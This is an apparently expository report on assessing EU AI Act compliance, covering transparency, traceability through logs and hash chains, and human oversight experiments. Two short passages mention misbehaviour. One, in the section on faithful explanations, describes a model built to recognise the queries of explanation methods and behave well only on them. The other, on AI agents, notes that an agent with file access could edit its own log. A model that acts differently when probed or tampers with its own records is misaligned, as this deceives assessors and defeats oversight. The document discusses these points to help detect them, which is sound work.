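IEEE 7001, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE in 2021, sets measurable, testable levels of transparency for each of five groups of stakeholders, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). *When Industry meets Trustworthy AI* (2024) gives automated driving systems, assisted-living robots and chatbots for medical diagnosis as examples of systems the standard covers. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) notes that the standard defines transparency as a transfer of information to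 a stakeholder. The same system can therefore do well for one group and badly for another. For example, a care robot might keep excellent records for accident investigators but give its user almost no information. For users, a low level might require only a manual, while a higher level might require a button that makes the robot explain what it just did.

An assessor using such a scale records a level for each group and the evidence for it. A hospital could then write a minimum level into its contract. But Article 13 requires an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency, and a scale alone can't determine which level is appropriate for an exam or a hospital ward. A high level also doesn't guarantee that the information is true, since the robot's explanation might be wrong.

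### Whether the information is true

To check this, the assessor needs the provider's test reports, the test data and access to the version on sale. They look through the instructions for claims that a test could refute, such as "works on a slow connection", and try them. For performance figures, they repeat the provider's test and, if possible, run another on new data. They record each claim with the method, the data, the software version and the result. They should also note claims that no test could refute, such as "designed with fairness in mind", because those give the university nothing to rely on.

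Even a true figure can mislead. Suppose the instructions for the exam software correctly list a sensitivity of 90% (the share of cheats it flags) and a specificity of 95% (the share of honest candidates it does not flag). Suppose also that 1% of candidates cheat.

Among 10,000 candidates there are then 100 cheats, and the software flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest candidates, which is 495 people. Of the 585 alarms, only 90 are right, or about 15%. As a formula, with *r* for the share of candidates who cheat:

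share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × *r*) / (sensitivity × *r* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*))

This share is called precision. It depends heavily on *r*, which the provider doesn't control. In the provider's own test, half of the recordings might show cheating, because real cheats are rare and it is easier to hire actors. Here is the same software in three settings, with 10,000 recordings in each:

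| Share who cheat | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (provider's test) | 4,500 | 250 | 95% | 92.5% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 94.5% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 95.0% |

Overall accuracy, the share of all candidates whom the software classifies correctly, rises slightly as the alarms become much less reliable. An invigilator who has read "95% accurate" may well conclude that a flagged candidate almost certainly cheated, when the odds are more than five to one against it. An alarm raises the probability of cheating from 1% to 15%, which is enough to justify watching the recording but not failing the candidate.

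The instructions must state the circumstances that affect the expected accuracy and, where applicable, help deployers interpret the output. On a natural reading, the exam software's instructions should therefore explain how precision depends on the cheating rate. The provider can't know the rate at each university, but it can print a table like this one. If the instructions give only overall accuracy, the assessor should record that the figure is true but not enough to interpret an alarm.

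### The choices behind an accuracy figure

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, discuss a real skin-cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app which always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. They argue that accuracy is never purely technical, because a provider has to make four choices to produce and judge an accuracy figure, and each involves deciding which errors are acceptable.

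The provider first chooses the metrics. Overall accuracy counts a missed cheat and a false accusation equally. Sensitivity does not count false accusations, and precision does not count missed cheats.

It then decides how to balance them. The popular F1 score combines precision and sensitivity in one number, which is 0.26 for the exam software when 1% of candidates cheat. A much more cautious product that caught only 15% of cheats but raised correct alarms 90% of the time would also score about 0.26. Honest candidates would greatly prefer the cautious one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that reporting precision and sensitivity separately makes such differences visible.

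The third choice is how to measure. A test set can have the right proportions of women and of older people and still contain hardly any older women, so the software's errors on that group would go unnoticed. If the data include several recordings of one person, it is often better to put them all in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the test won't show how well the software works on people it wasn't trained on. The provider also has to estimate the uncertainty in its results. If it measured the 90% sensitivity on only 100 cheats, the true value could plausibly be from about 83% to 94%.

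Finally, the provider sets a threshold for what is good enough. Annex IV requires providers to justify their metrics in the technical documentation, but according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, neither the Act nor existing standards specify how. They expect the harmonised standards to leave most of these choices to providers too. Their argument rests on the law and the research literature, so it doesn't establish how carefully providers choose in practice. It does suggest that an assessor should look for all four choices, with reasons the provider wrote down before seeing the results.

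As a general threshold, Schnurr proposes that a system should be at least as accurate as the average human doing the same task, or as a better non-AI system if one is in common use. Other AI systems would also count in the comparison once their level of accuracy had become established. A provider whose system fell short could still sell it by proving that its benefits to society outweighed its risks.

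An assessor can check whether a system meets the rule, for example by giving experienced invigilators the same recordings as the software. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether the system should be compared with the average human or the best one, and whether it has to do better on every metric or just one. They also think the answer depends on the system's role, since an app that replaces a dermatologist should meet a higher standard than one that supplements a family doctor. Some tasks also have no agreed right answer to measure against. Schnurr's own example is hiring, where it is unclear who would have been the correct choice.

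Schnurr favours low barriers for new systems unless the risks justify stricter rules. Companies including Amazon and Microsoft supported CERRE's project, as did regulators. The human average seems reasonable as a minimum, but it is less convincing as a sufficient level because one product can repeat the same mistake at hundreds of universities, whereas human invigilators make different mistakes.

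### Whether an explanation reflects what the model computed

Some systems also give reasons for individual outputs. The exam software might report that it flagged a candidate because of "frequent window switching". If the model is a short decision tree, the assessor can find the reason in the model itself. For more complex models, developers usually add a separate method to explain outputs afterwards. One popular method, LIME, makes many small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The explanation then describes the simple model, which may not match the original. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what the original model did.

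Schnurr concludes that Article 13 does not generally require explanations of individual outputs, because good information about the system is usually enough. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, lists explanation techniques as a way to meet several parts of the article. These positions are compatible, since a technique can help to satisfy a duty without being compulsory. But the instructions for use must be correct, so if they present a feature as explaining the output, the assessor should test whether it does.

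For this the assessor needs to run the system on inputs of their own. A few tests are fairly simple:

- **Removal.** The assessor edits the window switching out of the recording. The software's suspicion score should fall by more than it does after a random edit of the same length.
- **Repetition.** The assessor requests an explanation of the same recording several times. Schnurr notes that LIME can give different or even contradictory explanations of one input.
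- **Scrambling.** The assessor, or the provider under supervision, replaces the model's trained parameters with random ones. If the explanations stay the same, they can't depend on anything the model learned.

The record should give the number of cases, how the assessor picked them, and how often the explanation passed. A failed removal test is inconclusive, because an edited recording may be so unusual that the editing itself changes the model's output.

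A dishonest developer can also manipulate explanations. Methods like LIME query the model with slightly unnatural inputs, so a developer can build a model that recognises these inputs and behaves well only on them. Cheating is harder when the assessor compares the model's outputs for realistic recordings that differ in a single respect, such as whether the candidate uses a screen magnifier. The same comparisons can check the reasons a language model gives for its output, which can be fluent even when they are not what produced it.

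### Whether readers understand it

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, instructions should suit "the needs and foreseeable knowledge of the target deployers". They should also be in a language that deployers easily understand and, where appropriate, include examples of the system's limits and of uses to avoid. An assessor can judge some of this by reading the instructions, but someone who has spent a week on the technical documentation is a poor judge of what a new invigilator will understand.

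It is better to ask invigilators. The assessor receives the instructions, the provider's description of its intended customers, and the results of any user tests. They then recruit people who fit that description, let them read the instructions, and set them tasks:

- Of 100 candidates whom the software flags in an ordinary exam, about how many cheated?
- The software flags a candidate who uses a screen magnifier. How far should you trust the alarm?
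- May the university use the software to check essays that students write at home?

A second group answers without reading the instructions, so the assessor can tell whether the instructions helped. The record describes the participants, the questions, the pass mark the assessor set in advance, the share of correct answers to each question, and the most common mistakes. If most people answer "95" to the first question, the provider has to rewrite the instructions. Psychologists have long found that people, including doctors, handle such problems better with counts than with percentages, so "About 85 of every 100 flagged candidates are honest" would probably work better than the formula.

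Even faithful explanations need this kind of test. Schnurr cites experiments in which people were more likely to follow explanations that confirmed what they already believed, and in which an explanation of one case affected their decisions in later ones. In other research, people were worse at anticipating the output of some simple models than that of black boxes, so an assessor can't assume that users understand a system because its model is simple. Schnurr suggests that telling users how uncertain a particular output is may sometimes be more useful.

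Article 13 does not explicitly require a comprehension test, and there is no agreed pass mark or measure of understanding. A test's results also depend on who takes it. An invigilator who knows what an alarm means may still lack the time or authority to overrule it, which is a matter for human oversight.

### Complete documents and uninformed users

Critics can reasonably object that a provider that has to cover twelve entries will write eighty pages, which no invigilator will read on the morning of an exam. A warning about screen magnifiers on page 63 will protect the provider more than the candidate. Even complete information can be useless. Schnurr observes that knowing all the billions of parameters of a large language model would hardly improve anyone's understanding of its outputs.

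But people other than invigilators also read the document. The university's purchasing department can compare two products by their declared error rates, and its disability officer can search for the one relevant page. An inspector can test the statement on page 63 and hold the provider to it. None of them could do this if the provider had left the information out, so completeness has some value even when invigilators never open the document.

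The objection is also weaker against Article 13 itself than against how providers are likely to apply it. The instructions must be concise and comprehensible as well as complete, and deployers must be able to interpret the output. Eighty pages of instructions that do not help invigilators understand the system would not meet those requirements. But completeness takes by far the least effort to check and is the easiest to document, and under internal control the provider decides how thorough to be. Without further pressure, many files will probably contain a completed checklist but no evidence that anyone understood the instructions.

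A harmonised standard could require a one-page summary for the people who see the output, tested on about two dozen of them. This would take a few days for the exam software. The test would easily detect the mistaken belief that 95 out of 100 alarms are right, though it wouldn't detect every misunderstanding.

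## Assessing traceability

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct how a system produced a particular result and how that result was used. Instructions for use are little help when somebody disputes a result, because they describe how the system normally behaves. Suppose a woman applies for a job in March, after three years at home with small children, and the employer's ranking tool places her 212th out of 240. In November she hears that the tool may disadvantage parents, and she complains. Someone then has to establish which version of the tool ranked her, what data it used, how the employer had set it up, and who acted on the ranking.

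According to the European Commission's *Recital 71* page, traceability requires information on how a system was developed and how it performs throughout its lifetime. Technical documentation covers its development, and automatic logs cover its use.

### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications (unforeseen changes that require a new assessment) and to monitor the system after sale, and they must let deployers supervise its operation.

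That list doesn't include explaining a single decision, so a provider could argue that logging errors, unusual inputs and shifts in the average score is enough. But Article 12 also requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". For a tool that affects people's careers, a log that can't connect an applicant to a ranking is hard to call appropriate.

Article 12 prescribes particular contents only for remote biometric identification, for instance a system that compares faces in a railway station with a list of wanted people. Its log must contain at least:

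- the date and time at which each use started and ended;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

If a face recognition system misses a wanted person, the log need not contain that person's picture, and it may be impossible to find out why the system failed. Storing every traveller's face seems worse. The log entry for the database of wanted people is easier to get wrong, because the list can change daily. An assessor should check that the provider or the police can restore the list as it stood at the time of the match.

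### The draft standards on logging

Two unfinished standards would add detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the international technical specification and that JTC 21's prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act.

*EU AI Act: AI system logging* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarizes the draft of ISO/IEC 24970. Three kinds of event trigger a log entry: ordinary operation, automated monitoring, and human intervention. The table of contents of the German edition, DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), lists software errors, outlying inputs and user requests under operation, and detected bias and model drift under monitoring. For an error, the log must show how severe it was and what the system did next, such as trying again or alerting a person. Entries also record the time, the component and, where privacy permits, the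 user.

The draft does not prescribe a fixed log format, so two providers could both follow it and produce very different logs. An assessor will have to learn each provider's format. The draft does include a section on monitoring the logging component for anomalies, which matters because a broken logger leaves no record of the events it missed.

CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft of prEN 18229-1, contains requirements for identifying which events to log and continually reassessing that choice. It groups the events by the purposes in Article 12 and adds sections on storage, log protection, privacy and remote biometric identification. No heading mentions testing whether anyone can reconstruct a decision from the logs, though such a requirement could appear under a broader heading.

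The European draft standard on logging entered its Enquiry on 28 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* page forecasts publication on 30 May 2027, six months before the rules for Annex III systems apply. But anyone who follows the draft must also follow parts of other standards, including the unfinished one on risk management. If that one is late, providers can't fully apply the logging standard either. In the meantime, AESIA has a non-binding guide to records, which lists the general records-management standard ISO 15489-1 among its references.

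### How long the records last

The ten-year retention period for the technical documentation also applies to the documents on the quality management system, any decisions by notified bodies and the declaration of conformity. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep their logs with the records that financial law already requires.

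If a rejected applicant complains after eight months and the employer kept its logs for only six, nobody can establish which version of the tool ranked her, even if the provider has a thorough file on every version. An assessor should therefore compare the log retention period with the time people have to bring a claim. For a recruitment tool, a retention period shorter than that time is hard to justify as "appropriate".

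The ten-year rule in Article 18 also has a gap, because its list of documents includes neither the trained model nor the data sets. A provider could keep a complete description of a version it has deleted, so the assessor should ask to see an old version run.

### From the training data to one decision

To trace a result back to its origins, an investigator needs an unbroken series of records:

| Record | What it should identify | Where the Act requires it |
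|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data set, its origin, and how people selected, labelled and cleaned it | Annex IV, data sheets where relevant |
| Training | The methods, the settings and any model from another company | Annex IV, description of development |
| Model version | The exact file and how it differs from earlier ones | Annex IV, version and its relation to previous versions |
| Test results | The version, the test data, the results and the person responsible | Annex IV, test logs and reports, dated and signed |
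| Decision | The time, version, input, settings and output, and who acted on it | Article 12, but in this detail only by interpretation |

The investigator would start with the decision to reject the applicant. The log might show that version 4.2 ranked her and that the employer had given recent experience a high weight. The test report for version 4.2 might compare men and women but not cover career breaks. The data sheet might show that the model was trained on past hiring decisions at five firms. These records would suggest that her three-year career gap lowered her ranking, and the investigator could test this by running version 4.2 on her application again with the gap filled in.

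Each record has to identify the one before it, and version names are a poor way to do this. If two builds of the software were both called "4.2", the signed test report may describe the one that no customer received. A digital fingerprint is safer. This is a short string of characters that a hash function calculates from a file, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. With a good hash function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same fingerprint. If the test report and the log entry both contain the fingerprint of the model file, anyone can check whether they concern the same model.

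### How a hash chain reveals tampering

A hash chain can show whether someone has altered a log. The system calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the fingerprint before it. In a toy version for a log of applicants' scores, the system multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3, adds the applicant's score, and keeps the last two digits.

1. The system logs a score of 62. There is no previous fingerprint, so it starts from 0, and 0 × 3 + 62 gives the fingerprint 62.
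2. It logs a score of 48. Since 62 × 3 + 48 = 234, the fingerprint is 34.
3. It logs a score of 71. Since 34 × 3 + 71 = 173, the fingerprint is 73.
4. The provider sends the latest fingerprint, 73, to someone outside the company, who stores it with the date.
5. A year later, an assessor recalculates the chain. If someone has changed the 48 to 58, the fingerprints are now 62, 44 and 03. The last one should be 73, so the log is not the original.

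With this toy rule, a cheat could change the third score to 41 and get back to 73. SHA-256 rules out such repairs in practice. Step 4 is still essential, because anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate every fingerprint in it. The chain doesn't prevent tampering, restore the original entry, or protect against an entry that was false from the start.

Articles 12 and 19, which govern logs, do not mention tampering. Article 15 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties, but the provider or the employer has the most reason to alter the log after a complaint. An assessor can change one entry in a copy of the log and see whether the provider's check detects the change. The assessor should also get the stored fingerprint directly from the outside party that holds it.

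### Reconstructing past decisions

A provider may have all these records and still be unable to link them. The assessor can check this most directly by picking past decisions and asking the provider to reconstruct them. The Act does not prescribe this test, but passing it is probably the best evidence of traceability.

The assessor first writes down what counts as success. For the ranking tool, the provider might have two working days to identify the version, its training data, the employer's settings and the recruiter who acted on the result. The provider would then have to run that version again and get the same rank. This requires all 240 applications, since each one's rank depends on the others. Some systems use random numbers or give slightly different results on different hardware, so the assessor sets a tolerance for them in advance.

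The assessor must draw the decisions at random, preferably from the employer's own list of applicants. A sample drawn from the log cannot include decisions that the tool failed to log.

A conformity assessment takes place before the system goes on sale, so there are usually no real decisions to sample. The assessor can instead have the provider run several thousand trial applications, then return some weeks later and sample from those. A notified body could repeat the test on real decisions during its periodic audits, and a market surveillance authority could do so after a complaint.

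How many decisions to draw depends on the claim. Suppose the assessor wants to be able to state that fewer than 1% of decisions would fail. If exactly 1% would fail, each random decision has a 99% chance of success, and the chance that 299 out of 299 succeed is

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

or just under 5%. A higher failure rate would make such a run even less likely. So if the provider reconstructs all 299, the assessor can make the claim at 95% confidence. With 298, the chance would be just over 5%. In general, the number needed is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up, where *p* is the failure rate to rule out:

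| Claim: fewer than this share would fail | Decisions needed, all reconstructed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A sample of 299 works about equally well for any large number of decisions, whether 50,000 or five million. If the provider has to reconstruct each decision by hand, at half an hour each, 299 would take one person almost four weeks, so an assessor may settle for 59. A provider with well-organised records could write a script and finish all 299 in an afternoon.

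A single failure in the 299 decisions defeats the claim. An assessor who wants to allow for one failure needs 473 decisions and has to decide this at the outset. Starting with 299 and extending to 473 only after a failure gives the provider two chances to pass, so a tool with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### What a perfect score leaves untested

Failures may be concentrated in one place. Suppose 200 employers use the tool equally, and at one of them the logging has never worked. That employer accounts for 0.5% of all decisions, so the sample has a 22% chance of including none of them. The claim that fewer than 1% of decisions would fail would still be true, even though every decision at that employer would fail. The assessor can reduce this problem by also drawing a few decisions from every employer.

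Some events leave no trace outside the log. For example, the tool may have crashed before it scored an application, or a recruiter may have changed a setting for an hour and changed it back. The assessor has no list of such events to sample from, so they have to create some. They can submit invented applications, change a setting, provoke an error and disconnect the logger for a minute, noting the time of each event. They then look for each one in the log. This tests only the kinds of event the assessor thinks of.

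A log can also be complete but wrong. If four recruiters share one login, the provider will attribute all their decisions to the same person. A decision that the provider can reconstruct perfectly may still be unfair. In the case of the rejected applicant, a good log would mainly make it possible to prove that the decision was unfair.

### Data protection, storage and trade secrets

EU data-protection law generally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, and people can often request deletion. A log that allows someone to re-run a ranking contains, or points to, hundreds of CVs. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months unless data-protection law provides otherwise, but the provider has to work out what is still necessary.

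The provider can avoid some of the conflict by storing the applications separately and putting only their fingerprints in the chain. It can then delete a CV without breaking the chain. Someone could guess a short text and check the guess against its fingerprint, so the system should add a secret random number to each text before hashing it and delete that number along with the CV.

A decision cannot be reconstructed if the provider has deleted its data for privacy reasons. If the provider can show when and why it deleted the data, the assessor should count the decision as neither a failure nor a success in the test. The resulting claim about traceability covers only decisions whose data still exist. If data are missing for an unusually large share of decisions, the assessor should ask whether privacy is the real reason.

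Cost is a weaker objection to storing text than to storing video. A million applications of 200 kilobytes each take up 200 gigabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing them costs €4 a month. A thousand cameras that each produce two megabits per second would fill about 3.9 million gigabytes in six months, and storing that much would cost almost €78,000 a month at the same price. For video, it makes sense to keep only the recordings that led to an alarm or a match, as under Article 12 for remote biometric identification, and to accept that missed cases will be hard to investigate.

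Trade secrets are not a good reason to refuse an assessor access. Under Article 21, an authority that gives reasons can demand access to logs the provider controls, and it must keep them confidential. The provider can also carry out the reconstruction on its own computers while the assessor watches, so it doesn't have to hand over the model. Refusal is easier to justify when the secrets belong to a third party.

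### Outside models and tools

Many providers build their systems on another company's model, which they reach over the internet. If that company changes or retires the model, nobody outside it can run the old version. The provider can still log exactly what it sent, what came back, the settings and the version the company stated. These records are enough to establish what happened, but not to test whether a different input would have changed the result, for example if an applicant had not taken a career break. A provider that needs to run such tests should use a model it can keep a copy of, or get a contractual right to use old versions.

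Article 25 requires the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The AI Office may publish model terms for these contracts, but they would be voluntary, and a small recruitment firm has little power to negotiate with a large AI company. An assessor should read the contract and check how long the supplier promises to keep each version available.

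AI agents make reconstruction harder because they take actions as well as give answers. In the taxonomy by Nannini and colleagues, a recruitment agent may screen CVs, rank candidates, arrange interviews through a calendar and draft rejection emails. If it also looks up applicants on the web, the log has to contain the pages as the agent saw them, since they may change before anyone complains. The provider also has to save any notes the agent keeps between tasks. When several companies' systems take part, each holds only part of the record, and the parts need a shared identifier.

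Small gaps in the records also add up. If an agent takes 40 steps to fill a vacancy and the provider has a 99% chance of reconstructing each step, independently of the others, it has only a 67% chance of reconstructing the whole process. An assessor should therefore sample complete tasks, because sampling single steps would make the records look much better than they are.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. For Article 12, this almost follows from the wording, since logs must help to identify substantial modifications and nobody can identify a change that left no trace. The conclusion doesn't rule out agents in general. A provider can fix the model version, save the agent's notes and record every tool call. The recording should run outside the agent's control, because an agent with permission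 to edit files could otherwise edit its own log.

The paper advises providers to begin with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. An assessor can trigger each action in the inventory once and check that it appears in the log.

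## Assessing human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act covers an employee's ability to notice a system's mistakes, which a log of who approved each result cannot show. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. This oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

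Suppose a bank buys a tool that recommends approving or refusing loans, and a loan officer makes each final decision. The officer is the overseer, and Article 14(4) lists five things the officer must be able to do. It doesn't prescribe how, so the second and third columns of this table only give examples:

| The overseer must be able to | What the provider could build | What the bank would have to add |
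|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Alerts for unusual input | Training on the tool |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | A screen that shows the application before the recommendation | Enough time to think about each case |
| Interpret the output correctly | Explanations and estimates of uncertainty | Staff who understand lending |
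| Disregard, override or reverse the output | An override that takes no more effort than an approval | Permission to override without being penalised |
| Stop the system safely | A stop button | A manual procedure for the applications still waiting |

The tendency in the second row, automation bias, is the only human weakness that Article 14 names. The provider only has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. This is a weak requirement because people can know that they trust a machine too much and still do so.

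Article 14 allows a human overseer to monitor a system from outside and step in when necessary, without approving every output. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts this with EU data-protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and so seems to require a person to take part in the decision. Under Article 14, one officer could supervise thousands of automatic loan decisions, provided that officer could detect and correct the bad ones.

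### What a certificate issued before sale cannot cover

Article 14(3) lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises Article 26 as requiring the deployer to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority.

The conformity assessment takes place before the bank's officers start using the system. An assessor can test the override button but can't know that the bank will later allow officers 90 seconds per application, or that a manager will call anyone who overrides the system too often. If the provider's instructions require four minutes per application, the certificate depends on a condition that no assessor has checked and that the provider can't enforce, except perhaps by contract. The assessment covers the system and not the bank, although market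 surveillance authorities can investigate later.

### The two-person check

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a railway station. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu allows the two people to come from different organisations and one of them to be the person operating the system.

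The word "separately" matters because it affects how many false matches get through. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and follows it, the figure stays at 30%. An assessor should therefore check that the software hides the first verdict until the second reviewer has decided. Even then, the figure is probably above 9%, because two faces that look alike will tend to fool both reviewers.

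Requiring two reviewers to confirm each match also increases the number of true matches rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, and their errors are independent, together they will reject almost 10%. The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

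### Inspecting the design

An assessor can learn a good deal by using the software for an afternoon. If officers can approve a recommendation with one click but need a written justification and a manager's signature to override it, they will override less often than they should. The assessor can also press the stop button and check that waiting applications go to a manual queue instead of being refused by default.

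Most existing methods are of this kind, including all seven that Buscemi and colleagues list for Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods ranging from checklists to experiments. Its sample checklist covers whether the overseer knows about the tendency to trust AI too much and has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. Only the stop button concerns the system itself, so it is the only item an assessor could fully check before sale.

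Article 14 doesn't define "effectively". Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), writing mainly about automated decisions, similarly distinguishes effective from symbolic oversight by its positive effect on outcomes. On either definition, an assessor can use a checklist to identify oversight that is bound to fail, but not to establish that oversight works.

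Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. But the result will seldom be unclear, because checklist items, such as whether the system has a stop button, have yes-or-no answers. It would make more sense to base the decision to experiment on how much harm an unnoticed error could do.

### Planting errors

In such an experiment, people similar to the future overseers work through realistic cases in which the assessor has planted errors in some of the system's outputs. For the loan tool, the assessor could recruit loan officers from several banks and give them old applications, with the time per case that the instructions specify. The officers know that the tool makes mistakes, but not how many or where.

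The assessor has to know the right answer to every test case, which is difficult because nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. It helps to plant errors that experts agree on, such as a loan refused because the tool misread a monthly income as a yearly one. A second group of officers should decide the same cases without the tool, so that the assessor can tell automation bias from mistakes the officers would have made anyway.

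The **hit rate** is the share of the system's errors that an overseer catches. It is a poor measure by itself, since an overseer who overrode every output would score 100%. The assessor also needs the **false-alarm rate**, the share of correct outputs that the overseer overrides.

Psychologists analyse such results with signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to the oversight of AI. The theory separates two things that a simple accuracy score mixes up. **Sensitivity** is how well a person tells wrong outputs from right ones. **Response bias** is how readily the person overrides at all. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual formulas, with *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate:

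sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

response bias *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(98%) is about 2. A *d′* of 0 means the overseer can't tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. A high *c* means the overseer rarely overrides the system.

### 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong

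Suppose the loan tool makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. Assume that an override always reverses the decision, so that each justified override puts a wrong decision right and each mistaken override turns a right decision wrong. Compare an eager officer with a reluctant one:

| | No overseer | Eager officer | Reluctant officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | – | 80% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | – | 20% | 2% |
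| Errors left uncorrected | 50 | 10 | 35 |
| Right decisions turned wrong | 0 | 190 | 19 |
| **Total wrong** | **50** | **200** | **54** |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | – | 1.68 | 1.53 |
| Response bias (*c*) | – | 0 | 1.29 |

The eager officer catches most of the errors but still leaves four times as many wrong decisions as there would have been with no overseer, despite being slightly better than the reluctant officer at telling right outputs from wrong ones. This happens because there are 950 correct decisions that the officer could mistakenly override and only 50 wrong ones to fix. Oversight reduces the number of wrong decisions only if the hit rate is more than 950/50 = 19 times the false-alarm rate. The ratio is 4 for the eager officer and 15 for the reluctant one.

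An officer can improve by reserving overrides for cases where the evidence is very strong. On the theory's standard assumptions, the eager officer would do best by catching only about 18% of the errors and overriding about 0.5% of the correct decisions. That would leave about 45 wrong decisions, slightly fewer than with no overseer.

This comparison counts every mistake equally. In an emergency department, wrongly sending a very sick patient to the waiting room is much worse than examining a healthy one too soon. If an uncorrected error did as much harm as ten mistaken overrides, the totals would be 500 with no overseer, 369 with the reluctant officer and 290 with the eager one. An assessor therefore needs to decide how bad each kind of mistake is in order to judge oversight, and the provider should record that decision before the test.

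The example also leaves out breakdowns. If a data feed fails and every applicant's income appears as zero, even a mediocre officer will notice and stop the tool, and that alone may justify having an officer. Gaube and colleagues treat taking over from a failing system as the least demanding form of effective oversight, with detecting individual errors being harder. An assessor should test the officer's ability to take over separately, by simulating a breakdown and timing the response.

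### How many errors to plant

Making half of the outputs wrong gives the assessor plenty of data on errors, but it makes oversight look more effective than it is, as it did for the exam software. With 500 errors in 1,000 decisions, the eager officer would cut wrong decisions from 500 to 200 and look like an excellent safeguard. The assessor can correct for this by applying the measured rates to the error rate expected in practice. This correction is incomplete, because people usually miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

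Measuring the false-alarm rate takes the most data. With a hit rate of 30%, oversight does some good at a false-alarm rate of 1.5% but does harm at 2%. Suppose 20 officers each review 100 applications, of which five have a wrong recommendation, and together override 38 of the 1,900 correct ones. The measured false-alarm rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.5% to 2.7%, and the range is wider if the officers differ a lot. At four minutes per application, this experiment would take 133 hours of officer time. That is reasonable for a tool that thousands of people depend on, but it would be a burden for a small provider.

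An officer who sees only five errors may well catch all or none of them, which makes *d′* infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the number shown, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

The assessor should report both rates, since overall accuracy can hide the difference between them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared two ways of presenting AI support and found that designs with similar accuracy could shift how much evidence people required before deciding. Expertise in the subject did not prevent this shift.

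### Experiments with doctors

Medicine has some of the clearest experiments, because a diagnosis usually has a right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

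With correct suggestions, the radiologists rated around 80% of the mammograms correctly, whatever their experience. With wrong ones, the figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for the most experienced. The researchers invented the suggestions and made 12 of the 40 wrong, a higher error rate than one would expect from a product that hospitals would buy. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to an error than of how much harm a real product does.

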